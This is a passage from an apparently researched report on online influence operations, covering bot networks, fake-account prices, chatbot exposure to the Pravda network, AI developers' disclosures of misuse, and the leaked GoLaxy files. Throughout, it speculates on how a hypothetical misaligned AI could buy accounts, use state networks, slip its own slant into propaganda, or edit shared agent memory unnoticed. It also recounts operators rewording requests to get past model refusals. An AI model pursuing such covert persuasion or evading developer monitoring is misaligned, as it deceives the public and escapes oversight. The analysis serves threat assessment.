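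Such accounts can also hide information. Zhang quotes Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, who said in January 2026 that the Chinese government fills search results with pornography during unrest so that its citizens cannot find news. Bier estimated that 5 to 10 million accounts, registered before X tightened its sign-up rules, were available for this. That is one executive's estimate in a social media post, but Chinese-language users had complained of the same flooding during the protests of November 2022. Flooding doesn't require anyone to trust the accounts. If an accident at the port threatened to turn parliament against the scheduling system, a bot network could use the same method to make eyewitness reports harder to find.

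Storm-1516, a Russian operation known for staged videos, uses far fewer accounts and relies on other people's audiences. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes one case from October. An X account opened a month earlier posted two fake videos accusing a Democratic Senate candidate. Fifteen accounts that Darren Linvill of Clemson University identified as bots shared the post immediately. About twelve hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos themselves. One of these accounts had previously sought paid partnerships on X. Within 24 hours, one of the videos had about 857,000 views. X then suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two deleted their posts.

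These 19 accounts apparently reached many more people than Doppelgänger's thousand did, because three of them already had followers who paid attention. The view count may overstate their reach, since fake views are cheap. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) found that €10 would buy 156,000 fake views on X, so 857,000 would cost about €55. There is no evidence that anyone bought views here. Linvill himself doubts that such videos change people's minds, and thinks they mainly reinforce what their viewers already believe.

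Storm-1516's success suggests that an AI might not need a state's network. Influencers who accept money from Russian intermediaries might accept it from others, and an AI with funds and a plausible company name could approach them directly. Working through the state operation would still save it from having to find out which influencers will accept.

### The Pravda network and chatbot answers

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. It published some 3.6 million articles in 2024, but few people visit the sites. Several researchers therefore suspect that the articles are meant for search engines and chatbots rather than human readers. Search engines index the articles, and chatbots may then absorb them in training or find them when they search the web for an answer.

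NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested this in March 2025. It put 15 false claims that the network had spread to ten major chatbots, asking about each claim in three ways: as an innocent question, as a leading question, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about 33% of their 450 answers, and 56 of the answers linked to the network's articles.

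A study by Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, published that August in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, reached a very different figure. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots, and 5% of the answers repeated disinformation. About 8% mentioned sites in the Pravda network, and in most of those cases the chatbot warned that the source was unverified or disputed. The researchers concluded that the problem was a shortage of better sources on obscure topics, and found little evidence that Russia had successfully "groomed" the models.

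Much of the gap comes from the questions the studies asked. NewsGuard started from claims that the network was known to have published, and a third of its prompts came from a user trying to produce propaganda, so its test was much harsher than ordinary use. A chatbot that repeats one of the claims may also have learned it elsewhere, because the network mostly copies what others have published. Links to the network's own pages are stronger evidence that a chatbot drew on the network, and both tests found some. Alyukov and his colleagues explain that such links are likely on subjects no reliable outlet has covered, because a propaganda site may be the only source a chatbot can find. Both studies used chatbots from 2025, so their percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

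Doppelgänger's fake articles could reach chatbots the same way. Alethea found them in Google's index and warned that chatbots, especially Grok, might cite them in answers about the elections. A misaligned AI could use a network of websites to influence what other companies' assistants tell their users. This would be most likely to work on narrow technical subjects that few journalists cover, such as the safety record of one port's scheduling software.

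### The price of an account

Most platforms ask a new user to enter a code sent to a phone number, and vendors sell this verification step to people who want fake accounts. A Cambridge team began tracking their prices daily for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries, and published the results in *Science* in December 2025 as *Mapping the online manipulation economy*. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, a verification costs 10 cents on average for X and Instagram, but $1.02 for WhatsApp. Prices vary even more by country. The average across platforms was $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show identification, compared with 26 cents in the United States and 8 cents in Russia.

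Vendors also sell ready-made accounts. In the autumn of 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues at the NATO-affiliated centre in Riga that studied AI-run operations found new X accounts on sale for about 1.3 euro cents each. Accounts with a history cost far more. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) covers 38,253 offers collected from eleven public marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $157 across five platforms but $17 on X, where the typical account was listed with about 3,000 followers.

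| What the buyer gets | Price each | 1,000 accounts | 100,000 accounts | Source of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone verification for a new X account, world average | $0.10 | $100 | $10,000 | University of Cambridge |
| Phone verification in the United States, average across platforms | $0.26 | $260 | $26,000 | University of Cambridge |
| A new, ready-made X account | €0.013 | €13 | €1,300 | Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues |
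| An established X account with about 3,000 followers | $17 | $17,000 | $1.7 million, but only 3,319 were on offer | Beluri and colleagues |

The true costs are somewhat higher than the listed prices. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large provider's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. A buyer who had to pay for every failure at the worse provider would spend nearly five times the listed price per verified account. Platforms also remove fake accounts, which then have to be replaced. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought fake likes, comments and followers for their own posts, and identified 30,011 accounts that delivered them. Five weeks later the platforms had removed half of these on average, compared with 13% the year before. X removed 82% and TikTok only 4%. An operator who began with 100,000 accounts on X and lost them at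 the same rate would have 18,000 left after five weeks, and could verify replacements for about $8,200.

Money is hardly an obstacle to obtaining fake accounts. Phone verification for Doppelgänger's roughly 1,120 boosting accounts would have cost about $112 at the average price, while the Internet Research Agency's parent project had a monthly budget of around $1.25 million a decade earlier. Staff, offices and advertising were evidently the main expenses. A misaligned AI would therefore have much less reason to borrow a state's bot network, because it could obtain its own for little money.

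Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025) describes an October 2025 operation against a SIM farm in Latvia, in which police arrested seven people and seized 1,200 devices and 40,000 SIM cards. The network rented out phone numbers from more than 80 countries and had helped to create close to 50 million fake accounts. CyberScoop reported that Europol, the EU's police agency, said the service hid its customers' "true identity and location". Its known customers were fraudsters, who pretended to be a victim's child in an emergency or ran fake shops. The case shows that one criminal business could supply millions of fake accounts, but it doesn't link that business to any government.

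Governments may seldom buy in this market. Anton Dek, who led the Cambridge study, says state operations are hard to see there because they often have their own infrastructure, though he suspects they outsource some work to smaller vendors. The best sign of political demand is that some prices rise before elections. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, where a user's phone number shows which country it comes from. Prices did not rise for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered anywhere can join the debate. The pattern suggests demand for local numbers at election time, which could come from a foreign state, a domestic party or a firm working for either.

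None of these prices includes trust. The closest thing a buyer can pay for is followers, and real followers cost more than fake ones. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) found 25,404 accounts listed on one marketplace, with asking prices totaling $366.7 million, or about $14,400 each. In some subject categories, the median price per 1,000 YouTube subscribers was well above the $16.52 that earlier research had found for fake ones. Sellers may not get what they ask, however. The 1,590 sales with a disclosed price brought in $1.16 million, or about $730 each.

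Followers of a purchased account also expect it to stay on its subject. If a contractor bought a gardening account with 3,000 real readers and used it to attack the harbour, some would leave and others would wonder why the subject had changed. A similar change of subject exposed the Chinese operation that Wallis's team studied. Buyers may also struggle to find old accounts, since more than 70% of those that Beluri and colleagues could date were less than three and a half years old. An AI could build its own personas like Marta for the price of the verifications, but not quickly.

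### Fewer people watching

Public knowledge of these networks depends on investigators looking for them and publishing what they find, and the American government now does less of both. In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had shared warnings with social media companies. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department's office on foreign disinformation. In August, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced deep cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on the subject.

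The agencies still monitor foreign meddling. In October 2026 senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees described a recent classified report on it, according to NPR. Less information seems to reach the people who run elections. Intelligence officials scheduled a closed briefing on threats to the midterms for 15 October, the first of its kind in more than two years, but had to postpone it because they could not establish a secure connection with election staff. InternetUA reports that American officials familiar with the intelligence did not know of the campaign Alethea had found, although the agencies had noticed Doppelgänger becoming more active.

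Platforms' reporting has become patchy too. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reviewed it at the end of 2025, X's latest enforcement report covered 2024, and Meta published figures on fake accounts for Facebook but not for Instagram. TikTok was the exception and described in detail the covert operations it had removed. X has since announced some large removals, including one in October 2026 of 13,000 accounts allegedly linked to Iran, China and Russia (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*). Outsiders cannot check a total like this for mistakes, so it is less useful than the account data that Twitter released in 2019.

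A fall in the number of known operations after 2025 could therefore simply mean that fewer people were looking for them. Having fewer investigators also makes the public more dependent on companies such as Alethea and Graphika, which sell monitoring and so have a commercial reason to find threats.

Graphika has nevertheless debunked a claim that would have made the threat look bigger. Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex between 7 and 11 October 2026. Posts on X soon claimed that pro-Trump accounts and supporters of the German party AfD had fallen silent, implying that they were Russian bots that had lost power. Six such posts drew 6.3 million views, over seven times as many as Storm-1516's video had in its first day. A Czech member of the European Parliament shared the claim about the AfD, and the real *Le Parisien* repeated it. Graphika's *Yandex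 Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* traced the most-cited chart to a measure of automated web traffic, which came mostly from Yandex's own search engine and had nothing to do with social media accounts. AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts on the Sunday in question, down 4% from the week before. Graphika had been counting their posts since before the claim appeared, so it could show that their Sunday totals had swung by as much as 38% in the previous eleven weeks.

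## What AI developers see when operators use their models

AI developers can see parts of an influence operation that outside investigators can't. If the harbour contractor's staff use a hosted model such as ChatGPT or Claude, the company that runs the model can see them ask for ten versions of the line about the father, fixes to the code behind their accounts and edits to the monthly client report.

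The developer can no longer see the operation once the staff paste the finished text into Facebook. Anthropic acknowledges that its view "ends once it's live". Its investigators then search for matching text online and rely on public reporting and data from other companies. If the staff switch to an open-weight model, which they can run on their own computers, the developer sees nothing.

Even the activity that developers see can be hard to interpret. OpenAI describes requests to translate a text, modify code or create a website as a "gray zone", because they could come from a propagandist or from anyone else. Tips from outsiders help developers identify operations. Anthropic found a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a warning from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, and a Kenyan one after OpenAI passed on a lead.

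Users also reveal who they are through what they tell the model. Three Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic with foreign phone numbers and rerouted connections, but repeatedly told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. They were using it as an office assistant, and the work required that context. Such disclosures give developers good evidence of who runs an operation and how.

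### States, firms and exiles

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations that used Claude. Governments or their institutions ran four of them.

| Operation | Who ran it | Breakout rating |
|---|---|---|
| **States** | | |
| Radio and online propaganda in the Central African Republic | A Russian state-directed network | Four |
| Articles and broadcast scripts for Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | Staff and contractors of Russian state media | None given |
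| Campaign plans, personas and lists of targets | Three Iranian state institutions | Three |
| A campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Officials of the United Arab Emirates | Three |
| **Firms** | | |
| About 70 fake news sites aimed at six continents | LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Two |
| An election platform for Malaysia | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company | Two |
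| **Neither, as far as Anthropic could tell** | | |
| Impersonation and propaganda aimed at Iranians | People linked to an exiled opposition group | Two |
| Invented news for rural Bangladesh | One person, supporting a party that had lost power | Three |
| Posts praising a Kenyan minister | One unidentified person, who also marketed shops | One |

The Central African operation had the highest rating, and it owed its reach to a radio station. All Eyes on Wagner found that the Wagner Group, Prigozhin's mercenary company, had created and funded Radio Lengo Songo in 2017. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to write scripts for it that praised Russia and attacked France. The operator also got airtime on the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training scheme for journalists. An AI can write scripts for almost nothing, but it can't produce an FM transmitter or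 a working relationship with the government, so these give a misaligned AI a much better reason to use a state's operation than a supply of fake accounts would.

The three Iranian institutions used Claude mainly for administration. One belonged to the culture ministry, another ran what it called a cognitive warfare command room from a seminary in Mashhad, and the third was a cultural observatory. Claude helped them write operating manuals, design personas, compile databases of targets and plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. Anthropic thinks this work would otherwise have taken a fully staffed office. The institutions already had people to spread the results. The Mashhad group alone worked with dozens of activists and more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms.

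The Emirati campaign targeted a few influential people as well as the public. Its operator, whom Anthropic links to Emirati officials with high confidence, used a file of doctrine to tell Claude in hundreds of sessions that its mission was to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". The campaign had about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. The operator also compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament and wrote testimony about the war in Sudan for two people to give to the UN Human Rights Council as independent witnesses. Neither speech was to mention the Emirates. Anthropic states in its overview that someone delivered ghost-written testimony at a live session of the council, but says in its detailed account of the case that it cannot confirm this.

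Firms sell similar services. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri used Claude to build a platform that combined census data, electoral data and millions of voter records, and planned messages about race, religion and royalty for each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies. The platform also ran about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. A million fake views on X would cost about €64 at the price the Riga researchers found, so the voter records were probably a more valuable part of the product than the accounts. But Anthropic found no sign that real communities took up the platform's material, and nobody has shown that the targeting worked.

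Anthropic linked one of the nine operations to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, and found that at least four of the people involved worked for the group's official media. The operators had a shared AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts were unaware of the impersonation. The operators also analysed nearly 52,000 messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. They used the impersonation accounts to send an invented news headline to more than thirty contacts.

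The Breakout Scale can underrate private relationships. For example, it places this operation in Category Two, below the Bangladeshi livestreams. Private contact is also hard for developers to assess. In a 2025 case that combined public posts with private approaches, OpenAI rated the public posts at the low end of Category Two and had too little evidence to judge the private approaches.

Some of Anthropic's ratings look too high even for public activity. It put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three although it found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the channels that carried them. It put the Emirati operation in the same category because it was active on several platforms. There is no evidence in either case that several communities shared the material, so Category Two would fit both better.

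### China's "cyber special operations"

One careless user revealed a much larger organisation to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a person associated with Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Communist Party at home and abroad. One status report claimed that 300 operators worked on these campaigns in the user's province alone, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. Together, the teams ran thousands of accounts and posted on more than 300 foreign platforms.

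ChatGPT had little to do with the campaigns themselves. According to the status reports, the teams used open-weight models on their own machines, including the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, to monitor critics and to translate and write posts. OpenAI could not confirm this, but the content it found online did not appear to come from its own models. OpenAI probably learned about the campaigns only because the user edited the reports with ChatGPT.

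OpenAI could match some of the user's claims to public evidence. The user claimed that operators had spread false news of the death of a dissident, Jie Lijian, with an obituary and pictures of a gravestone. Voice of America's Chinese service had described such a hoax in 2023. There was no public trace of other activities the user claimed, such as Chinese operators posing as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident.

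The user recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, under 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments. These figures on audience reaction are more credible than most because an official trying to impress a superior would be unlikely to invent such poor results.

Harassment may have worked better than persuasion. The user claimed that operators had provoked a dissident called Hui Bo into arguments on X and then reported his replies thousands of times, until X restricted his account. OpenAI found that the account was restricted in November 2025 and that searches for his name brought up impostors. It couldn't establish that the operators were the cause, and Hui Bo was still posting. Still, a misaligned AI trying to get rid of the port inspector might find it easier to make her account hard to find than to change her readers' minds.

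### Two campaigns about American AI

In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reported two more groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably came from China. According to the report, the first, "Data Center Bandwagon", was likely run by a team at a private technology company that worked for provincial governments. The team posed as Americans and complained that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. The second, "Tech and Tariffs", used language typical of China's public security system and drew cartoons of President Trump that attacked American trade policy.

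Most of the posts in both campaigns had little or no visible engagement. OpenAI placed the campaigns in Category One, which is for activity on a single platform, although it also describes the data-centre group as posting on several. The campaigns also took up an argument that Americans were already having. SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* cites a Gallup poll in which more people said they would oppose a data centre near their home than a nuclear power plant.

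OpenAI had a stake in this case because it depends on data centres, and because accounts that interacted with the "Tech and Tariffs" network had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. OpenAI calls the debate about data centres legitimate and does not claim that the campaigns changed public opinion. Even so, publicising a few ignored Chinese posts about electricity prices makes it easier to dismiss the many Americans who sincerely hold the same view.

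### A fake think tank and seven invented journalists

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation it called "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one it called "Bogus Bylines". OpenAI placed Dark Clark in Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted to receive that rating.

The rating is based on a hoax in Peru. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian operators claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, and a Polish news site picked up the story. In response, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning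 entry for people who profess support for Bandera.

The rating is defensible, but it depends on the story being amplified by one politician who already had reason to like it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) also reports that the operators took credit for other events they had nothing to do with, and that OpenAI warned against taking their claims of impact at face value. The press coverage and the politician's response are independent evidence that this story spread, but the evidence that the operators started it is weaker because it includes their own boasts.

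AI played a minor part in the operation. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. The exceptions described in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) were forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. Some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

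People did much of the remaining work without knowing whom they worked for. The operators seem to have controlled a research centre in Latin America through a persona called "Mia Clark", and its local employees did real research in good faith. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI saw signs of a connection to Politology, a successor to Prigozhin's influence operations. Anthropic linked the Central African radio operator to the same organisation. The employees accepted an invented person as their boss, so they might not have noticed if an AI had taken over her account, though the superior who read the reports would have been harder to fool.

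Bogus Bylines used AI for more of the persuasive work. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and drafted emails offering the articles to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names at about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher who traced the bots behind Storm-1516's videos, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write English that real outlets would publish. OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a firm for hire but couldn't identify the firm.

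OpenAI placed the articles in Category Four and the same operators' social media comments, which few people noticed, in Category Two. But some of the articles needed no editor's approval. One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can sign up and post without prior review by staff.

OpenAI's other cases show the same difference between articles and comments. "No Bell", a likely Russian operation, published commentary in African news outlets under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a supposed graduate of the University of Bergen whose photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. "Trolling Stone" defended an alleged Russian cult leader after his arrest in Argentina. Both had little success on Facebook, but reached the low end of Category Four because news sites ran their articles. Bot Mutiny reports that, across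 the 30 influence operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real media tended to spread further than those that relied on fake accounts.

An operator connected to Rybar, a Russian network with a large Telegram following, generated seven tweets from one prompt, and six X accounts each posted one. This happened to let OpenAI compare accounts while the source of the text stayed the same. The tweet from an account with more than 600,000 followers had over 150,000 views, while the tweet from an account with 827 followers had 57. The wording differed between tweets, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, but wording is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 2,600 to one. OpenAI put this operation, "Fish Food", at the top of Category Three.

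Nimmo had made a similar point two years earlier, when he said that AI helped operators produce and translate more material but did not solve their main problem, distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). Models have improved a lot since then, but OpenAI's later cases still support his point. The point supports Advantage, but only for operations with outlets and accounts that people already follow.

### How much judgement operators left to the models

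Operators used AI for very different kinds of work. In the table, the model's share of the decisions grows from top to bottom.

| What the model did | Examples | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote up work that people had already done | Dark Clark's reports to superiors; Chinese status reports | Everything except the wording |
| Wrote posts and scripts to order | Batches of 50 tweets in Kenya; captions and voiceovers for RT | The subject, the message and whether to publish |
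| Designed plans and software | Malaysia's election platform; Iranian manuals and persona systems | The purpose, and whether to use the result |
| Assessed people | Advice on which Central African radio staff to keep; profiles of Iranians | What to look for, and what to do about each person |
| Invented stories in automated batches | Fake news for rural Bangladesh | The party to support, the tone and the publishing schedule |
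| Talked to targets and worked from lasting memory | The Iranian exiles' shared agent | Whom to impersonate, the doctrine and which content to approve |

People chose the cause and the enemies in all of these operations, and often supplied the message too. The Kenyan operator gave Claude the topics, talking points and hashtags, and mainly needed it to reword one opinion so that it seemed to come from fifty people. In "No Bell", a manager sent edits and detailed feedback on the articles in Russian.

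Managing staff gave Claude some influence over the operation. In Bangui, Claude wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and drew up criteria for scoring journalists' articles. The operators scored the articles themselves, then asked Claude which employees to keep or dismiss. A misaligned AI in this position could favour staff who asked few questions. The operators still made the final choice, and Anthropic doesn't report how often they followed Claude's advice.

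The Bangladeshi operator automated far more. A program requested content in batches, each with 15 headlines, three detailed false stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions, or 100 batches. Other software turned the stories into videos and scheduled them for YouTube. The operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake" and may not have read every story.

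The Iranian exiles' agent could keep working without someone directing each session because it stored instructions in memory files that persisted between sessions. Different users added banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts, and one loaded the group's founding doctrine for the others to use. Such files save users from repeating instructions, but they also let anyone who can edit them, including an AI agent with the right permissions, alter the work of people they have never met. In this case, staff corrected content and a committee approved it, so someone would probably have noticed an obvious change of message.

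More automation did not bring more reach. The operation in Category Five left almost nothing to AI, and in the Category Four radio operation a person supplied the talking points each day. The two most automated operations were in Categories Two and Three. There are few cases, however, and the successful operations had better outlets, which also tend to have editors. A misaligned AI could have slipped its own message into the Bangladeshi videos fairly easily, but it would have reached only a handful of little-known channels. It would have reached far more people through RT, but professional staff there were checking the text.

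### Refusals and what operators did next

Models sometimes refused to help, and the operators usually found another way. In October 2025 the Chinese law enforcement user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. The plan included fake complaints from foreign residents and attacks over the cost of living. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on a campaign with almost the same outline. The campaign had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

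The campaign achieved very little, but probably not because of the refusal. OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag on several platforms, with videos that had no more than four views each. According to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

Other operators changed their requests rather than switching tools. Claude refused to help the Central African operator name real people as militants, which could have led security forces to act against them, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. When Claude objected to the political criteria for scoring staff, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and continued. The Malaysian platform's builders negotiated milder wording after Claude identified one of their dossiers as material for political defamation. A contributor to Russian state media told the model to stop warning that claims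 were unverified and to present them as confirmed.

The refusal to name militants may still have protected people, because an accusation is less dangerous when it names no one. ChatGPT also refused the data-centre group's request for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. Safeguards were less reliable in some of Anthropic's surveillance cases. Claude refused to produce a report for a Chinese security user, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control. In another case, it complied over many sessions.

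Operators can also return after a ban. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that OpenAI had exposed a year earlier. It came back and used other companies' AI tools to make videos. The Bangladeshi operator had rotated through 29 Claude accounts. In the Kenyan case, OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about someone who had returned to OpenAI's service after a ban, and Anthropic then found related activity on Claude. Sharing such leads makes it harder for operators to move between developers' services, but it doesn't help when they use an open-weight model.

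Refusals are designed to stop a person from misusing an obedient model. They offer much less protection against a misaligned AI, which would have no reason to refuse work that served its own aims. If the port scheduler wrote posts against the inspection bill on its own initiative, it would have no human request to refuse.

### What developers choose to publish

Developers choose which operations to disclose. Anthropic states that it selected its most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical misuse. States ran four of the nine influence operations it reported, but this is weak evidence of their share of the total. The published cases probably also overrepresent careless users, because a disciplined user who asks only for translations may never be noticed.

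Anthropic's influence cases are also limited to its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and don't include the more capable Fable and Mythos. The cases are good evidence that operators gained speed and volume from the less capable models, but we can infer little from them about what the strongest current models could do for operators.

AI developers have reasons to appear both vigilant and blameless. The French agency's network had been running for months when Anthropic disrupted it, since most of its accounts dated from June and July 2025 and the report covers only disruptions from December onwards. Anthropic nevertheless writes that it disrupted the network early, before the network could build an audience. The network had published at least 8,913 articles with little visible engagement, so it may have been failing on its own. Anthropic's admission that its safeguards worked unevenly is more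 persuasive, because the company had no commercial reason to make it.

Outsiders can check some cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that ranked countries by "sovereignty" and flattered Russia. ChatGPT users in Russia wrote posts to promote it, but the site's own articles did not come from OpenAI's models. Investigators found that 34 of the 36 site articles they examined were copies. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three. The institute insisted that it was legitimate. Fortune (2026) then contacted experts listed on its site. One had not known that the institute was using her name, and other listed experts had died before it existed.

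None of the influence operations in these reports involved a model that tried to sway the public for its own reasons. This is only slight evidence against Motive, because the investigators were looking for customers who broke the rules. A model that added its own slant to a customer's propaganda would be hard to detect this way, since the account, the payment and the request would all be the customer's.

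## Leaked files and court records on contractors and their audience data

Contractors keep records that platforms and AI developers seldom see. The harbour contractor would have a payroll, a price list, a database of coastal voters and a set of slides promising the client results. Since 2023, leaks, undercover reporting and court filings have made several such collections public. They show much more about budgets and staff than investigators can infer from posts. But contractors wrote much of the material to win money, so they may describe a plan as a finished product.

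### GoLaxy's owners and its denial

In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of documents in Chinese. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, he pasted chunks of them into a language model to find out what they were. They came from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that analyses public opinion. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions had apparently leaked them. Goldstein and Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin, later made the archive public in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

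An institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010, according to *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act*, a Salt Lake Tribune essay by the same two researchers. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) found in corporate records that government bodies still own almost a third of the company and that its largest shareholder is Sugon, a state-backed supercomputer maker. Benson and Goldstein (2026) explain in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* that the academy commonly develops technology and spins off companies that sell it to the state.

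GoLaxy told the *Times* that it was a "purely independent commercial enterprise" with no ties to any government agency. It denied building a bot network or doing any work on Hong Kong or elections, and said it relied mainly on open data and did not specially collect data on American officials. While reporters waited for its answer, the company deleted pages about its government work from its website. Much of the denial conflicts with its own files. GoLaxy staff wrote in one design document that the academy's laboratory would supply the servers and the company would handle security. The developers said in a script for a presentation to academy leaders that they had several hundred humanlike bot accounts.

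### From a profile to a message

According to the *Times*, GoLaxy collects 1.8 million WeChat articles, four million X posts and 10,000 Facebook posts a day. By the time its developers wrote an undated progress report, they had stored 32 million Twitter accounts and 246 million posts, along with 45 million accounts from the Chinese platform Weibo.

The company calls its propaganda system GoPro, and the developers described it in four steps. Software first looks for political events that people are discussing. It then identifies the people and organisations driving the discussion and records their opinions and habits. Next, staff use AI tools to draft a response, looking for errors in an opponent's argument or disagreements among opponents. Finally, the system distributes the response through personas and measures the reaction.

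For the harbour, such a system might find that inland taxpayers were angry about the cost and identify an accountant whose posts they often shared. It would draft a reply about household bills, and a persona who also seemed to be an accountant would publish it under one of her posts. Goldstein and Benson's essay describes profiles that cover a person's values, emotions and vulnerabilities, and personas that adapt as they talk, but the two acknowledge that the files contain no examples of such conversations.

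The profiles may have been much cruder than this. The Twitter data averages fewer than eight posts per account, which is little to base a psychological portrait on, although active users would have posted far more. The progress report lists gender, age, occupation, location and education as the details to infer. A database design for one part of the system adds follower counts and posting statistics, but has no field for personality or emotion. A marketing department might keep similar records. Experiments can test the separate question of whether messages written for one person's profile persuade better than ordinary ones.

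### What GoLaxy had and what it wanted

| Part of the work | What GoLaxy claimed to have | What it planned or lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Several hundred personas on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram, which staff could run from one control panel | The money and technical work to produce convincing personas in bulk |
| Profiles | Stored data on 32 million Twitter accounts, more than 170,000 of them probably in Hong Kong | Detailed profiles of 200,000 Hong Kong users |
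| Writing | Tools that continue a text, reword it and suggest source material | A system that tells China's story automatically |
| Clients | Parts of the system in use at the Ministry of State Security, a military intelligence bureau and the office for Hong Kong affairs | More funding, and closer work with the propaganda department and the internet regulator |
| Taiwan | A database of politicians and organisations, and a report on election debate | Lists of at least 1,000 people in each of four political groups |
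| United States | Lists of politicians and influencers | A dashboard for following the 2024 election |

GoPro's developers told academy leaders that they had taken only the first step of a long march, and that the state had not yet given them a project or money for it. The Record puts GoLaxy's staff at nearly 1,000, but only about fifty people worked on GoPro. In planning slides, the team complained that it lacked special data and clear uses for its work. A shortage of internet addresses also limited how often the bots could like posts or follow people, according to a scheduling note from November 2020.

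GoLaxy's sales plan was optimistic too. It set a 2020 target of 42 million yuan (about $6 million) for security clients and assigned 22 million of that to three salespeople the company had not yet hired. For 2021, the GoPro team promised ten academic papers and ten patents or software registrations, but set no target for changing people's opinions.

GoLaxy wrote in a research proposal that Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy, had helped elect Donald Trump and played an important part in Ukraine's Orange Revolution. The revolution took place in 2004, nine years before Cambridge Analytica opened. GoLaxy was evidently repeating a legend about another influence contractor to persuade the state to pay for something similar.

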